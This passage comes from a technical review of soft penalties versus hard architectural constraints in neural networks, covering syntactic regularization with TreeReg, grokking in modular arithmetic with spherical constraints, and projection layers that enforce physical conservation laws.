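- "is very" + "happy", with score SCIN(2, 3) + SCIN(4, 4)

The parser chooses the first. Writing out the scores and cancelling the term they share, the first split leads by

d(h₂, h₁) + d(h₃, h₂) + d(h₄, h₂) − d(h₃, h₁) − 2d(h₄, h₃).

If the two splits tie, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With a lead of 1, it falls to 0.31. Training can increase the lead by bringing the vectors at "very" and "happy" closer together, which counts double, and by moving the vector at "is" away from its neighbours. The lead can't exceed 3, so the loss never drops below about 0.05, and the penalty always has some effect on the vectors. There are also losses for "he is very happy" and for the whole sentence. Two-word phrases add no loss because they have only one split.

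A network could lower some of these losses by making the vectors of different words nearly identical, but it would then predict the next word badly, which would raise L_LM. Nandi and colleagues trained a model on news text with the penalty, and its independence scores averaged 1.29 for real phrases and 0.98 for other stretches of words. Without the penalty, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.65.

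### Results on questions and tense

For the question and tense tasks, Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per condition. They applied the penalty to two of the eight heads in the second layer, once every 20 steps. The table shows averages, with standard deviations across seeds for the accuracy scores.

| | Questions: correct first word | Steps until the score settled | Tense: correct main verb | Steps until the score settled |
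|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 42.1% ± 15.4 | 460,000 | 47.2% ± 16.7 | 427,000 |
| TreeReg | 99.6% ± 0.7 | 43,000 | 90.4% ± 6.3 | 391,000 |

The penalty made training on the question task about ten times faster and removed nearly all the variation between seeds. On the tense task, it raised the score almost as much as it did on questions but saved little training time. The best runs without the penalty reached 66.9% on questions and 71.1% on tense.

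A network trained with TreeReg could encode every phrase correctly and still move the first auxiliary to the front, because TreeReg doesn't penalize the linear rule itself. The penalty presumably makes the hierarchical rule easier to learn, because once the network represents "your zebras that don't dance" as a unit, it can more easily find the auxiliary that follows. With the penalty, the network could learn the structure of such statements from the copying examples alone.

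TreeReg's improvement is large partly because the baseline here was weak. The plain transformers trained by Murty and colleagues and by Ahuja and colleagues averaged roughly 75% to 90% on questions and 75% to 80% on tense. Compared with those, TreeReg gains 10 to 25 points on questions and 10 to 15 on tense, instead of the 57 and 43 in the table. Its consistency across seeds on questions is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, although four seeds is a small sample.

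### Effects on ordinary language modelling

Nandi and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text and tested their grammar with BLiMP and SyntaxGym. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. SyntaxGym checks whether a model assigns low probability to particular words where grammar makes them unexpected. They used the Penn Treebank as text from outside the training data.

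| Training text | Penalty | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity on familiar text | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| News | TreeReg | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Wikipedia | None | 71.0 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 331.5 |
| Wikipedia | TreeReg | 72.5 | 73.7 | 17.8 | 411.1 |
| Wikipedia and some news | None | 71.5 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia and some news | TreeReg | 74.1 | 76.7 | 19.7 | 50.8 |
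| News, after large-scale pretraining | None | 80.7 | 83.9 | 9.24 | 15.2 |
| News, after large-scale pretraining | TreeReg | 81.9 | 85.5 | 9.41 | 14.3 |

Grammar scores rose in all four settings, but perplexity on familiar text worsened by between 2% and 8%. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity improved in three settings and worsened by 24% in the fourth, where the model learned word prediction from Wikipedia alone while the penalty used parsed news sentences. The model's perplexity on those sentences was around 300, and Nandi and colleagues suspect that the vectors the penalty was shaping were still poorly trained for such text. Adding one batch of news for every 20 of Wikipedia solved the problem. For the models trained on news, the Penn Treebank test hardly counts as outside text, since both the test and the training news come from the *Wall Street Journal*.

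The last two rows are for Sheared Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on a very large amount of text. TreeReg added only 1.2 points on BLiMP and 1.6 on SyntaxGym. Nandi and colleagues conjecture that the unstructured biases a model acquires in large-scale pretraining are harder to change. The model also had less room to improve, because further training on news without the penalty had already raised its BLiMP score by 7 points.

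The penalty brought some improvement even when only 1% of the sentences had parses. A TreeReg model trained on half the news text also scored higher on SyntaxGym than the plain model trained on all of it. Applying the penalty every tenth step to a quarter of the heads lengthened training by about 25%, not counting the time to parse the text.

When Nandi and colleagues gave TreeReg randomly generated parses of the news text as a control, the SyntaxGym score was 71.8, practically the same as with no penalty. The BLiMP score still rose to 73.4, so nearly half of that gain didn't depend on correct trees. Transformer Grammars with wrong trees, by contrast, scored far below a network that had no trees at all. The penalty therefore seems much less sensitive to wrong trees, but the tests weren't equally severe, because TreeReg acted on two of eight heads in one layer, whereas the mask applied to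 the whole network. Nandi and colleagues also didn't report perplexity for the random-tree model, the measure on which wrong trees hurt Transformer Grammars most visibly.

The network's later layers can discard the structure. A simple procedure extracts a parse from the chosen heads by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring split. In the 16-layer news model, the resulting trees were close to random at the first layer. They matched the parser's trees with an F1 score of 95 out of 100 at layer 12, where the penalty acted, and were close to random again by layer 16. Nandi and colleagues conclude that the last layers compute something non-syntactic from the tree-like vectors they receive.

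The penalty's effect also depends on how it measures independence. A version that used the cosine of the angle between vectors scored 70.6 on BLiMP, below the model with no penalty. The chosen setting, layer 12 with two heads, was the best of 21 combinations on SyntaxGym and Penn Treebank perplexity. These are also two of the headline measures, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. Still, 19 of the 21 combinations beat the plain model on both measures, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

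### A test with a known shortcut

Nandi and colleagues then fine-tuned Sheared Llama on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on such data often rely on shortcuts, and a smaller dataset called MoNLI exposes one of them. "The man does not own a mammal" implies "The man does not own a dog", but the reverse doesn't hold. A model that correctly relates dogs to mammals but ignores the "not" gets both directions wrong.

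| | MultiNLI | MoNLI | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.5% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 65.9% | 1.9% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned with TreeReg | 68.1% | 43.5% | 45.8% |

Guessing would score far above 1.9% on a test with two correct labels, so the fine-tuned model must have learned a rule that gives the wrong answer almost every time. With TreeReg, the model made about 42% fewer errors on MoNLI, and its accuracy on MultiNLI also rose slightly. But its MoNLI accuracy, 43.5%, was still lower than before fine-tuning, when the model was close to chance on MultiNLI. The penalty weakened the shortcut without the model learning how negation works. On MED, a similar test with a wider range of sentences, TreeReg recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

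### Penalties on attention

TreeReg shapes the vectors that attention heads produce, while other penalties act on the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws on each word. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (Yoshida, Someya and Oseki, 2024) trained one head to attend to earlier words according to their distance from the next word in a syntactic tree. If D is the number of links between the two words, the target weight is proportional to e⁻ᴰ, so each extra link cuts it by a factor of 2.7. The penalty measures how far the head's weights are from these targets. Like TreeReg, the method needs no parser after training.

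In "the author next to the senators is good", the verb agrees with "author", not with the nearer noun "senators". In a *dependency tree*, which links each word to the word it modifies, "author" is the closest of the earlier words to "is", so the target directs the head to the word that determines the verb's form. With dependency trees, the average SyntaxGym score over two seeds rose from 71.7 to 77.1, while perplexity stayed about the same. Trees of nested phrases, the kind TreeReg uses, gave 75.8. Random distances gave 69.0 and word-order distances gave 70.1, both below the 71.7 of the model with no penalty, so the gain came from the syntax.

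Yoshida and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 1 and found the best SyntaxGym score at 0.5, while perplexity worsened steadily as the weight increased. Supervising one attention head generally worked better than supervising several. Attention that matches a tree is only a proxy for grammatical ability, and a model that fits it too closely can get worse at grammar.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a penalty that could push in either direction. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In ordinary training, some of its heads abruptly come to focus on words that are linked in the dependency tree, and its grammar scores rise soon afterwards. To test whether the first change causes the second, Chen and colleagues added

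λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

to the loss, where the sum runs over linked pairs of words and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
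| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the grammar score, which is good evidence that such attention helps a model learn grammar. Constantly promoting it, however, did not improve grammar and made the model much worse at everything else. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies, and that briefly suppressing it lets the model learn those first. The benefit of early suppression was small and was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the suppression just as the network was acquiring an alternative strategy produced the worst models.

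TreeReg and tree-planting may have avoided the drawbacks of constant promotion because they left most attention heads unconstrained, but the three penalties differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Comparing the penalty with tree-structured networks

TreeReg scored 99.6% and 90.4% on McCoy and colleagues' tasks, close to the tree-structured network's 99% and 94%. A soft penalty can therefore lead a network to the hierarchical rule about as reliably as computation along a tree does. Both methods depend on parses, so neither shows that a network can find the right structure unaided. But at test time the TreeReg model received only the words, while the tree-structured network needed a correct tree for every sentence and for the question it was about to produce.

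We can't tell from these scores which method steers learning more strongly. The tree-structured network was recurrent and used early stopping, while the penalised network was a transformer that trained for 500,000 steps and learned to predict every word, which favours the hierarchical rule even without a penalty. Nandi and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, so they have no score comparable to the tree-structured network's 69% for complete questions. They also didn't retrain their model on data that clearly followed the linear rule, as McCoy and colleagues did to see how easily such data overrides a preference for the hierarchical rule.

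Comparisons on ordinary text are no more conclusive. Nandi and colleagues list a SyntaxGym score of 82.3 for Pushdown Layers, an architecture that tracks how deeply each word is nested in a partly built tree and adjusts attention accordingly. That is 2.3 points above TreeReg, and perplexity is better than the plain transformer's, but the model has to build a tree as it processes text. When Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, reimplemented Pushdown Layers and trained it on the same corpus, it scored 74.6, although they left out one group of tests. The 7.7-point gap between the two Pushdown Layers scores is larger than the 2.3-point gap between Pushdown Layers and TreeReg. Huang and colleagues' own architecture, which adjusts attention using a graph of the semantic links between words, scored 79.7, compared with 72.1 for their plain transformer, with almost no change in perplexity.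 It also has to predict structure as it processes text, and it learns to do this from two auxiliary losses, so it combines auxiliary losses with an architectural constraint.

Architectural changes may work better than auxiliary losses on pretrained models. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, attached a side branch that reads parse trees to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A learned gate controls how much the branch contributes. BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.1% in one model and from 80.0% to 84.6% in the other, compared with TreeReg's gain of 1.2 points on Sheared Llama. However, the baselines and training data differ, and the branch needs a parse of every input even after training.

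The case for a hard mask is weaker in larger models. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on text with the parse trees written into it. Models with ordinary attention generally matched or beat those with masks like the one in Transformer Grammars, though not on every test. At 1 billion parameters, the best model with trees did better on grammar than a plain model given meaningless extra tokens to equalize the computation, but had no clear advantage on practical tasks. Nandi and colleagues did not use TreeReg to pretrain a model of that size from scratch, so it is unknown whether its benefits would shrink in the same way.

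## Modular arithmetic: confining activations to a sphere or penalizing their length

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and a typical experiment trains a small network on 30% of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 37 comes after 36.

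A network can fit the training sums perfectly either by memorizing a table or by learning a general method of addition. Held-out sums are enough to tell these solutions apart, whereas in the grammar tasks both rules passed the ordinary test. The open question is what makes the network learn the general method, and how quickly it does so.

### Grokking and weight decay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks trained on tables like this can memorize first and generalize much later. In one run on division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out examples took almost a million steps to catch up. They called this delayed generalization *grokking*. Weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data needed to generalize compared with most of the alternatives.

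Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the general method that a small transformer learns for addition modulo 113. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then adds the angles of the two inputs using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. A wrong answer that nearly ties at one value does worse at the others. The network in the main experiment used five values, and removing everything else from its outputs cut its loss by 70%.

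The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). The circular method then developed gradually until about epoch 9,400, while test performance stayed poor. Over the next few thousand epochs, as weight decay removed the memorized table, the network suddenly started to get held-out sums right. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't generalize at all without weight decay or some other regularization. But Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only possible cause.

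*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why weight decay would favour the general method. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct answers grow, even after every answer is right. Larger scores generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A *circuit*, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation, is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training builds the memorizing circuit faster, but the general circuit is more efficient, so weight decay slowly shifts the network from one to the other. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When training could strengthen both at the same speed,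 the test loss fell without a delay.

Which solution weight decay leads to also depends on the amount of data. The table needs larger weights for each extra sum it stores, while the general circuit stays the same. Below some critical dataset size, the table should therefore need smaller weights than the circuit. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalized, continued training them on datasets below that size, and found that they went back to memorizing. Near the critical size, the networks generalized only partially, reaching 83% test accuracy in one case. So weight decay leads to the intended solution only when that solution needs smaller weights than the alternatives.

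Weight decay also acts slowly. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives a grokking delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The relationship held for modular addition across an 84-by-90 grid of settings. In the clean two-feature problem, a shortcut weight fades on the same timescale. Stronger decay shortens the delay only up to a point, because too much of it stops the network from fitting even the training data.

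According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay also grows with the logarithm of ‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖², the ratio of the memorizing solution's squared weight norm to the general solution's. If the two norms were equal, there would be no delay. That suggests preventing the large memorizing solution from forming, instead of waiting for weight decay to shrink it.

### Rescaling activations to unit length

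A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, and every layer operation adds its output to that vector. The circular method needs only the vectors' directions, but a network can also lower its training loss by making the vectors longer, which raises the scores without improving the method. Standard normalization, such as LayerNorm, doesn't fully prevent this because it includes a learned scale.

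Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removes vector length as a variable. The network divides each vector by its length before every attention or feed-forward operation, and again after adding the operation's output, so all the vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. Yildirim also normalizes the *readout* weights, which turn the final vector into scores, and multiplies the result by 10. Each score is therefore ten times a cosine and stays between −10 and 10.

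The table shows the average number of epochs needed to generalize on addition modulo 113, over ten runs each.

| Learning rate | LayerNorm, weight decay | Sphere, weight decay | Sphere, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 820 |

Without weight decay, the sphere was about 22 times faster at the lower learning rate and 9.5 times faster at the higher one. It was about 13 times faster on multiplication. Training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate period of memorization. The networks still learned the circular method, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies in their outputs preserved over 99% of their accuracy.

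Adding weight decay to the sphere constraint slowed learning at the higher rate. Yildirim's explanation is that weight decay can shrink the weights without raising the loss, because rescaling cancels the effect on the output. As the weights shrink, an update of the same size changes their direction more, which makes training unstable.

The same constraint failed on another task from Power and colleagues, combining two rearrangements (permutations) of five objects. Order matters in this task, unlike in addition, and earlier studies found that networks that learn it don't rely on a simple circle. The spherical networks reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but never generalized, with or without weight decay, whereas LayerNorm networks generalized in eight of ten runs. Yildirim concludes that the sphere helps only when its geometry suits the task, but doesn't claim that it makes the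 permutation task impossible.

The spherical networks had evidently memorized the permutation examples, so confining activations to a sphere doesn't rule out memorization. The sphere fixes the length of vectors, but it only biases which solution the network learns, the memorized table or the general method.

Yildirim also constrained attention so that each of the three input symbols always received a third of the weight. LayerNorm networks then learned addition without the delay in all ten runs. Fixed attention did not meaningfully speed up learning on permutations.

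Spherical networks can work on less uniform data if the constraint is flexible. Yildirim points to nGPT, a language model architecture that also keeps its vectors on a sphere but learns scaling factors that can partly undo the restriction. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT trains 4 to 20 times faster than a standard transformer.

### Penalizing the wrong length

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, use a penalty instead. If h is a vector of d activations in a hidden layer, they minimize

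L + λ(1/d)(‖h‖ − √d)²,

averaged over the training examples. At the target length of √d, the average squared activation is 1. A vector twice that long adds exactly λ to the loss, or 0.05 at their usual setting. In transformers, they apply the penalty to the output of each layer operation before it joins the running vector, so the running vector itself can still grow.

They compared the penalty with strong weight decay on addition modulo 97, and with ordinary training on three-digit addition.

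| Network and task | Comparison | Length penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, modular addition | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs | 6.3× |
| Small transformer, modular addition | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs | 1.5× |
| 10-million-parameter transformer, three-digit addition | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps | 2.3× |

The sixfold speed-up is uncertain because Tiwari and colleagues also report 6,167 epochs for the penalty on what appears to be the same feed-forward task, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2.5 times. In that comparison, LayerNorm without its learned scale took 8,000 epochs, so simple normalization provided much of the benefit.

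The penalty was most useful when data was scarce. With 30% of the sums modulo 97 used for training, the penalty led to generalization after about 27,000 epochs, while strong weight decay had not done so by 50,000.

Tiwari and colleagues propose that the classification loss tends to lengthen vectors, which keeps the network in a memorizing solution. The penalty's gradient points only along the vector, so it opposes this growth without directly changing the vector's direction. In penalized networks, the share of the gradient along the vector was about 0.15 times what a random direction would give. The researchers suggest that more of the training then goes into turning the vectors, which the circular method requires. The penalty also made the loss surface much flatter around the solution. Because all these changes happened together, the researchers describe the evidence for their mechanism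 as correlational.

Flatness probably doesn't determine whether a network learns the general method. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained networks on modular addition with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss surface. On its own, the optimizer found flatter solutions, but the networks kept memorizing. When it was combined with weight decay, the networks generalized in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone. Harwani also constructed memorizing and general solutions that were equally flat by one common measure. With enough training data, the general solution had smaller weights.

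Tiwari and colleagues show that as λ grows, their penalty approaches training on a sphere of radius √d. Yet learning was fastest at λ = 0.05 and took 9,900 epochs at λ = 1, about as long as the 8,200 epochs at λ = 0.001. Yildirim's model, held exactly on a sphere, learned quickly, but it used a different radius and readout, and it constrained the running vector itself. On a small language-modelling task, the penalty did not speed up learning and slightly worsened perplexity, from 4.9 to 5.0.

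### Separating the ingredients in 960 runs

Yildirim's design differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways at once. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) used 960 training runs to separate the effects of these differences. In 160 of the runs, they tested every combination of four choices: rescaling the vectors, normalizing the readout weights, multiplying the scores by 10, and using weight decay. They trained ten one-layer networks per combination on addition modulo 113 for up to 50,000 epochs. A run succeeded if its held-out accuracy passed 95%. The table gives the number of successful runs and the average epoch at which they passed 95%.

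| Readout | No sphere, no decay | No sphere, decay | Sphere, no decay | Sphere, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 2 (44,100) | 0 | 10 (4,500) |
| Scores × 10 | 0 | 10 (21,900) | 0 | 10 (2,760) |
| Normalized | 0 | 10 (24,680) | 9 (911) | 10 (660) |
| Normalized, scores × 10 | 0 | 10 (9,420) | 10 (1,240) | 10 (820) |

With weight decay, unconstrained networks took 8 to 37 times as long as matching networks confined to the sphere. The ratio in the top row comes from only two successful unconstrained runs. The unconstrained networks had no LayerNorm. Yildirim's network with LayerNorm took 7,800 epochs at the same learning rate, so the speedup over a more standard transformer is probably closer to tenfold.

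All 20 spherical networks failed when they had neither weight decay nor a normalized readout, so the sphere alone was not sufficient. This is probably because the readout weights can still grow, which raises the scores just as longer vectors would. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where one weight was penalized and the next grew to compensate. Normalizing the readout prevents this, and the spherical networks then no longer need weight decay.

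Hampton and colleagues caution that rescaling the vectors also changes the size of the scores, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the sphere's geometry from that of the change in scale. Scale clearly affects how long generalization takes. In spherical networks with a normalized readout and weight decay, it took 580 to 820 epochs on average when the multiplier was between 1 and 10, but over 7,400 when the multiplier was 100.

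### Where the spherical design failed

Hampton and colleagues also tested Yildirim's full design, with the sphere, a normalized readout, a multiplier of 10 and no weight decay. The input vectors in this version contained sines and cosines at five frequencies from the start. It succeeded in all ten runs on addition and multiplication modulo 113, but in only one of ten on subtraction and none of ten on addition modulo 59.

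The subtraction result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sphere helps whenever a task can be solved using angles on a circle, because subtracting numbers only means subtracting angles. But the experiments included no ordinary network for comparison on subtraction or on addition modulo 59, so those tasks may simply have been harder. For addition modulo 59, 30% of the sums is only about 1,040 examples.

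The depth experiments did include an ordinary network, trained with weight decay.

| Layers | Ordinary network: successes (average epoch) | Full spherical design: successes (average epoch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 (44,100) | 10 of 10 (720) |
| 2 | 10 of 10 (16,660) | 9 of 10 (2,378) |
| 3 | 10 of 10 (13,060) | 3 of 10 (3,667) |
| 6 | 10 of 10 (8,240) | 10 of 10 (14,060) |
| 9 | 9 of 10 (14,378) | 2 of 10 (3,800) |
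| 10, 11, 12 and 16 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The large advantage at one layer was partly due to an unusually poor baseline. With six layers, the ordinary network was faster, and with ten or more, the spherical design never succeeded. Because the two designs differ in several ways, including weight decay, these failures can't be attributed to the spherical constraint itself.

In 25 separate two-layer runs per design, every network passed 95% at some point, and the spherical ones did so about 11 times sooner. After 50,000 epochs, however, five spherical networks had fallen back below 95%, compared with two ordinary ones.

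### Why the soft and hard results don't settle the comparison

Hampton and colleagues also tried a soft version, the penalty λ(‖h‖ − 1)², with eight weights from 0.001 to 100 and ten runs at each weight. None of the 80 runs passed 95% held-out accuracy. The best average was 43%, at λ = 100. The full spherical design succeeded in every run, after 720 epochs on average.

Hampton and colleagues say this doesn't show that hard constraints are better, because their test did not match the setup of penalties that had worked. Its target length was 1, whereas √d for these networks is about 11.3. Tiwari and colleagues had found that halving their target length raised the time to generalize from 2,460 to 8,200 epochs. The two studies also penalized different vectors and used different readouts and training settings. The spherical design differed from the penalized one in its output geometry as well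 as in using a hard constraint. Accuracy was highest at the largest penalty weight tried, so a still larger one might have done better. Hampton and colleagues recommend a new comparison with the same target length and readout for both methods.

### One algorithm, circuits of different sizes

Networks that learn the same general method can carry it out differently. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) influenced how networks carry out the method by changing the *learning rule*, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates, without changing the architecture or the loss.

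They trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. To measure how widely the first layer spread its work, they took the length aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the effective number of neurons,

(Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ².

The effective number of neurons would be 128 if half the neurons had equal outgoing weights and the rest had none. Standard training gave about 154. Sager and colleagues then rescaled each neuron's gradient, keeping its direction, so that every neuron in the layer received an equally strong learning signal. The effective number rose to 254, or 99% of the layer. The networks still used the circular method, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

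The difference comes from the balance between learning and weight decay within each neuron. Under standard training, some neurons receive weak gradients, so weight decay shrinks them until they contribute almost nothing. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron, not the gradients, spread the circuit just as widely.

The two kinds of network have nearly the same accuracy on held-out sums, but they respond differently to later changes. The spread-out circuit kept more of its accuracy when neurons were removed at random. When the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights were removed first, the concentrated circuit could lose 62% of its neurons and stay above 90% accuracy, while the spread-out circuit could lose only 20%. The concentrated circuit also adapted to subtraction in 640 epochs, while the spread-out circuit took 1,540 and a new network took 1,410. Much of this advantage came from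 its nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task. Without them, adaptation took about twice as long.

The learning rule can also determine whether a network generalizes. Under feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random weights, networks fitted the training sums, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues suggest that learning signals that don't follow the loss gradient can sustain weights that weight decay would otherwise remove.

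## Symmetries and physical laws: exact layers or penalty terms

In physics and engineering, designers can often write part of the intended rule as an equation. For example, energy that enters a column of air must either leave it or stay there, and rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged. A designer can build such a rule into the network or add a penalty for breaking it. Because both methods can use the same equation, comparing them is cleaner here than it was for vector lengths in modular arithmetic.

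### Projecting outputs onto a constraint

Suppose a network has two outputs that must sum to 6, and it produces 3 and 4. A *projection layer* replaces them with the nearest pair that satisfies the rule. The sum is too large by 1, so the layer takes half off each output and returns 2.5 and 3.5. For any set of linear equations Ay = b that has a solution, the layer computes

y − A⁺(Ay − b),

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. In the example, A is the row (1, 1), b is 6 and A⁺ is the column (½, ½). The layer has no adjustable weights, so training cannot undo it.

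The layer also affects what the network learns. Raising both raw outputs by the same amount doesn't change the final answer, so training provides no signal about their sum, and the network only has to learn their difference.

The soft alternative adds λ(y₁ + y₂ − 6)² to the loss. If the targets are 3 and 4 and the rest of the loss is ordinary squared error, the outputs that minimize the total loss have a sum that exceeds 6 by 1/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.33 at λ = 1 and 0.005 at λ = 100. Labels that sum to 6 remove this conflict, but a network trained on limited data still makes errors, and some of them break the rule.

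Inequalities need a correction only when the raw output violates them. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear inequalities by projecting the output onto different combinations of them and keeping the nearest result that satisfies them all. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Its layer alternates between two simpler projections, so it meets some constraints only to a precision that depends on the number of repetitions.

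Grontas and colleagues also point out that softening a constraint can leave a problem without a solution. For example, maximizing y subject to y ≤ 1 gives y = 1. If a penalty replaces the constraint and adds less than one unit of loss per unit of excess, the loss keeps falling as y increases, so it has no minimum.

### A climate emulator with four conservation laws

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual clouds, so they need an approximate rule for how clouds move heat and water. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained networks to supply this rule, using 42 million examples from a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet. Each network received 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted 218 others. The correct predictions conserve energy, water,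 and two kinds of radiation.

In the hard version, the network predicted 214 outputs and calculated the last four from the conservation equations. The soft version minimized (1 − α) times the prediction error plus α times the violation of those equations. Both columns of the table give mean squared values on test data, in the same units.

| Model | Prediction error | Violation of the laws |
|---|---|---|
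| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 150 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with α = 0.01 | 150 | 38 |
| Network, penalty with α = 0.99 | 380 | 3.0 |
| Network, exact layers | 150 | below 10⁻⁹ |

The unconstrained network had half the error of linear regression but violated the physical laws more severely. A small penalty cut the violation by more than half with almost no increase in error. A very large penalty still left some violation and more than doubled the error. The exact layers removed the violation and raised the error on validation data only from 149 to 152. Exactness matters here because a climate model applies the learned rule repeatedly, and small violations of energy conservation can add up to a larger effect than that of greenhouse gases.

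Unlike projection, calculating some outputs from the others puts the whole correction on the calculated outputs. In the earlier example, it would keep the first output at 3 and set the second to 3. Beucler and colleagues found larger errors in the outputs calculated this way. They could reduce these errors by giving those outputs more weight in the loss, though too much weight raised the overall error.

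Enforcing the conservation laws did not guarantee good predictions far outside the training conditions, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate. The four conservation equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs free. They exclude any solution that creates energy, but a network can satisfy all four and still make wrong predictions.

### Penalties and projections with little data

One might expect a penalty to do worst when there are few examples from which to learn the constraint. *Tree-Preconditioned Differentiable Optimization and Axioms as Layers* reports a test with 256 training examples. The task was to predict how often people would choose each option from every menu that can be made from eight options, 1,024 probabilities in all. The probabilities had to be consistent with a population whose members each rank the options in a fixed order. One consequence is that adding an option to a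 menu can't make people choose an existing option more often.

The soft version used a penalty weight of 50, the best value from a grid search. Its violations fell on the training examples but stayed high on new ones. With a projection layer, violations were around 10⁻¹⁶ on both, which is as close to zero as the computer's arithmetic allows. The projected network's test error was also orders of magnitude lower. However, the correct answers were generated by another network followed by the same projection, so the hard version had exactly the right form. Real choices might not have that form.

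Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains on a simpler problem. They trained networks on 50 points from a curve with known upper and lower bounds. The average squared error was 0.0045 with a penalty and 0.0020 with their exact layer, but the error varied so much over five runs that the difference is uncertain. The largest violation was 0.0074 with the penalty and zero with the layer.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to solve optimization problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. The penalized network missed every equation, by 0.016 on average. The exact network satisfied all of them and came within 2% of a conventional solver's average result. It took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with about a millisecond for the penalized network and 26 seconds for the solver.

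The layer works best if the network trains with it in place. Zhao and colleagues trained a robot controller this way, and the robot got close to its goal without hitting any obstacles. When they added the projection to an unconstrained controller only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. On a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better, the jointly trained controller still scored about twice as high as a penalized controller that broke 2.6% of the constraints.

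### Violations between the points where training checks

Some rules must hold over a whole range of inputs, and a penalty can check only a sample of them. Suppose a function must never decrease, and training checks its slope at every multiple of 0.01. The function

f(x) = 0.1x + sin(200πx)/(200π)

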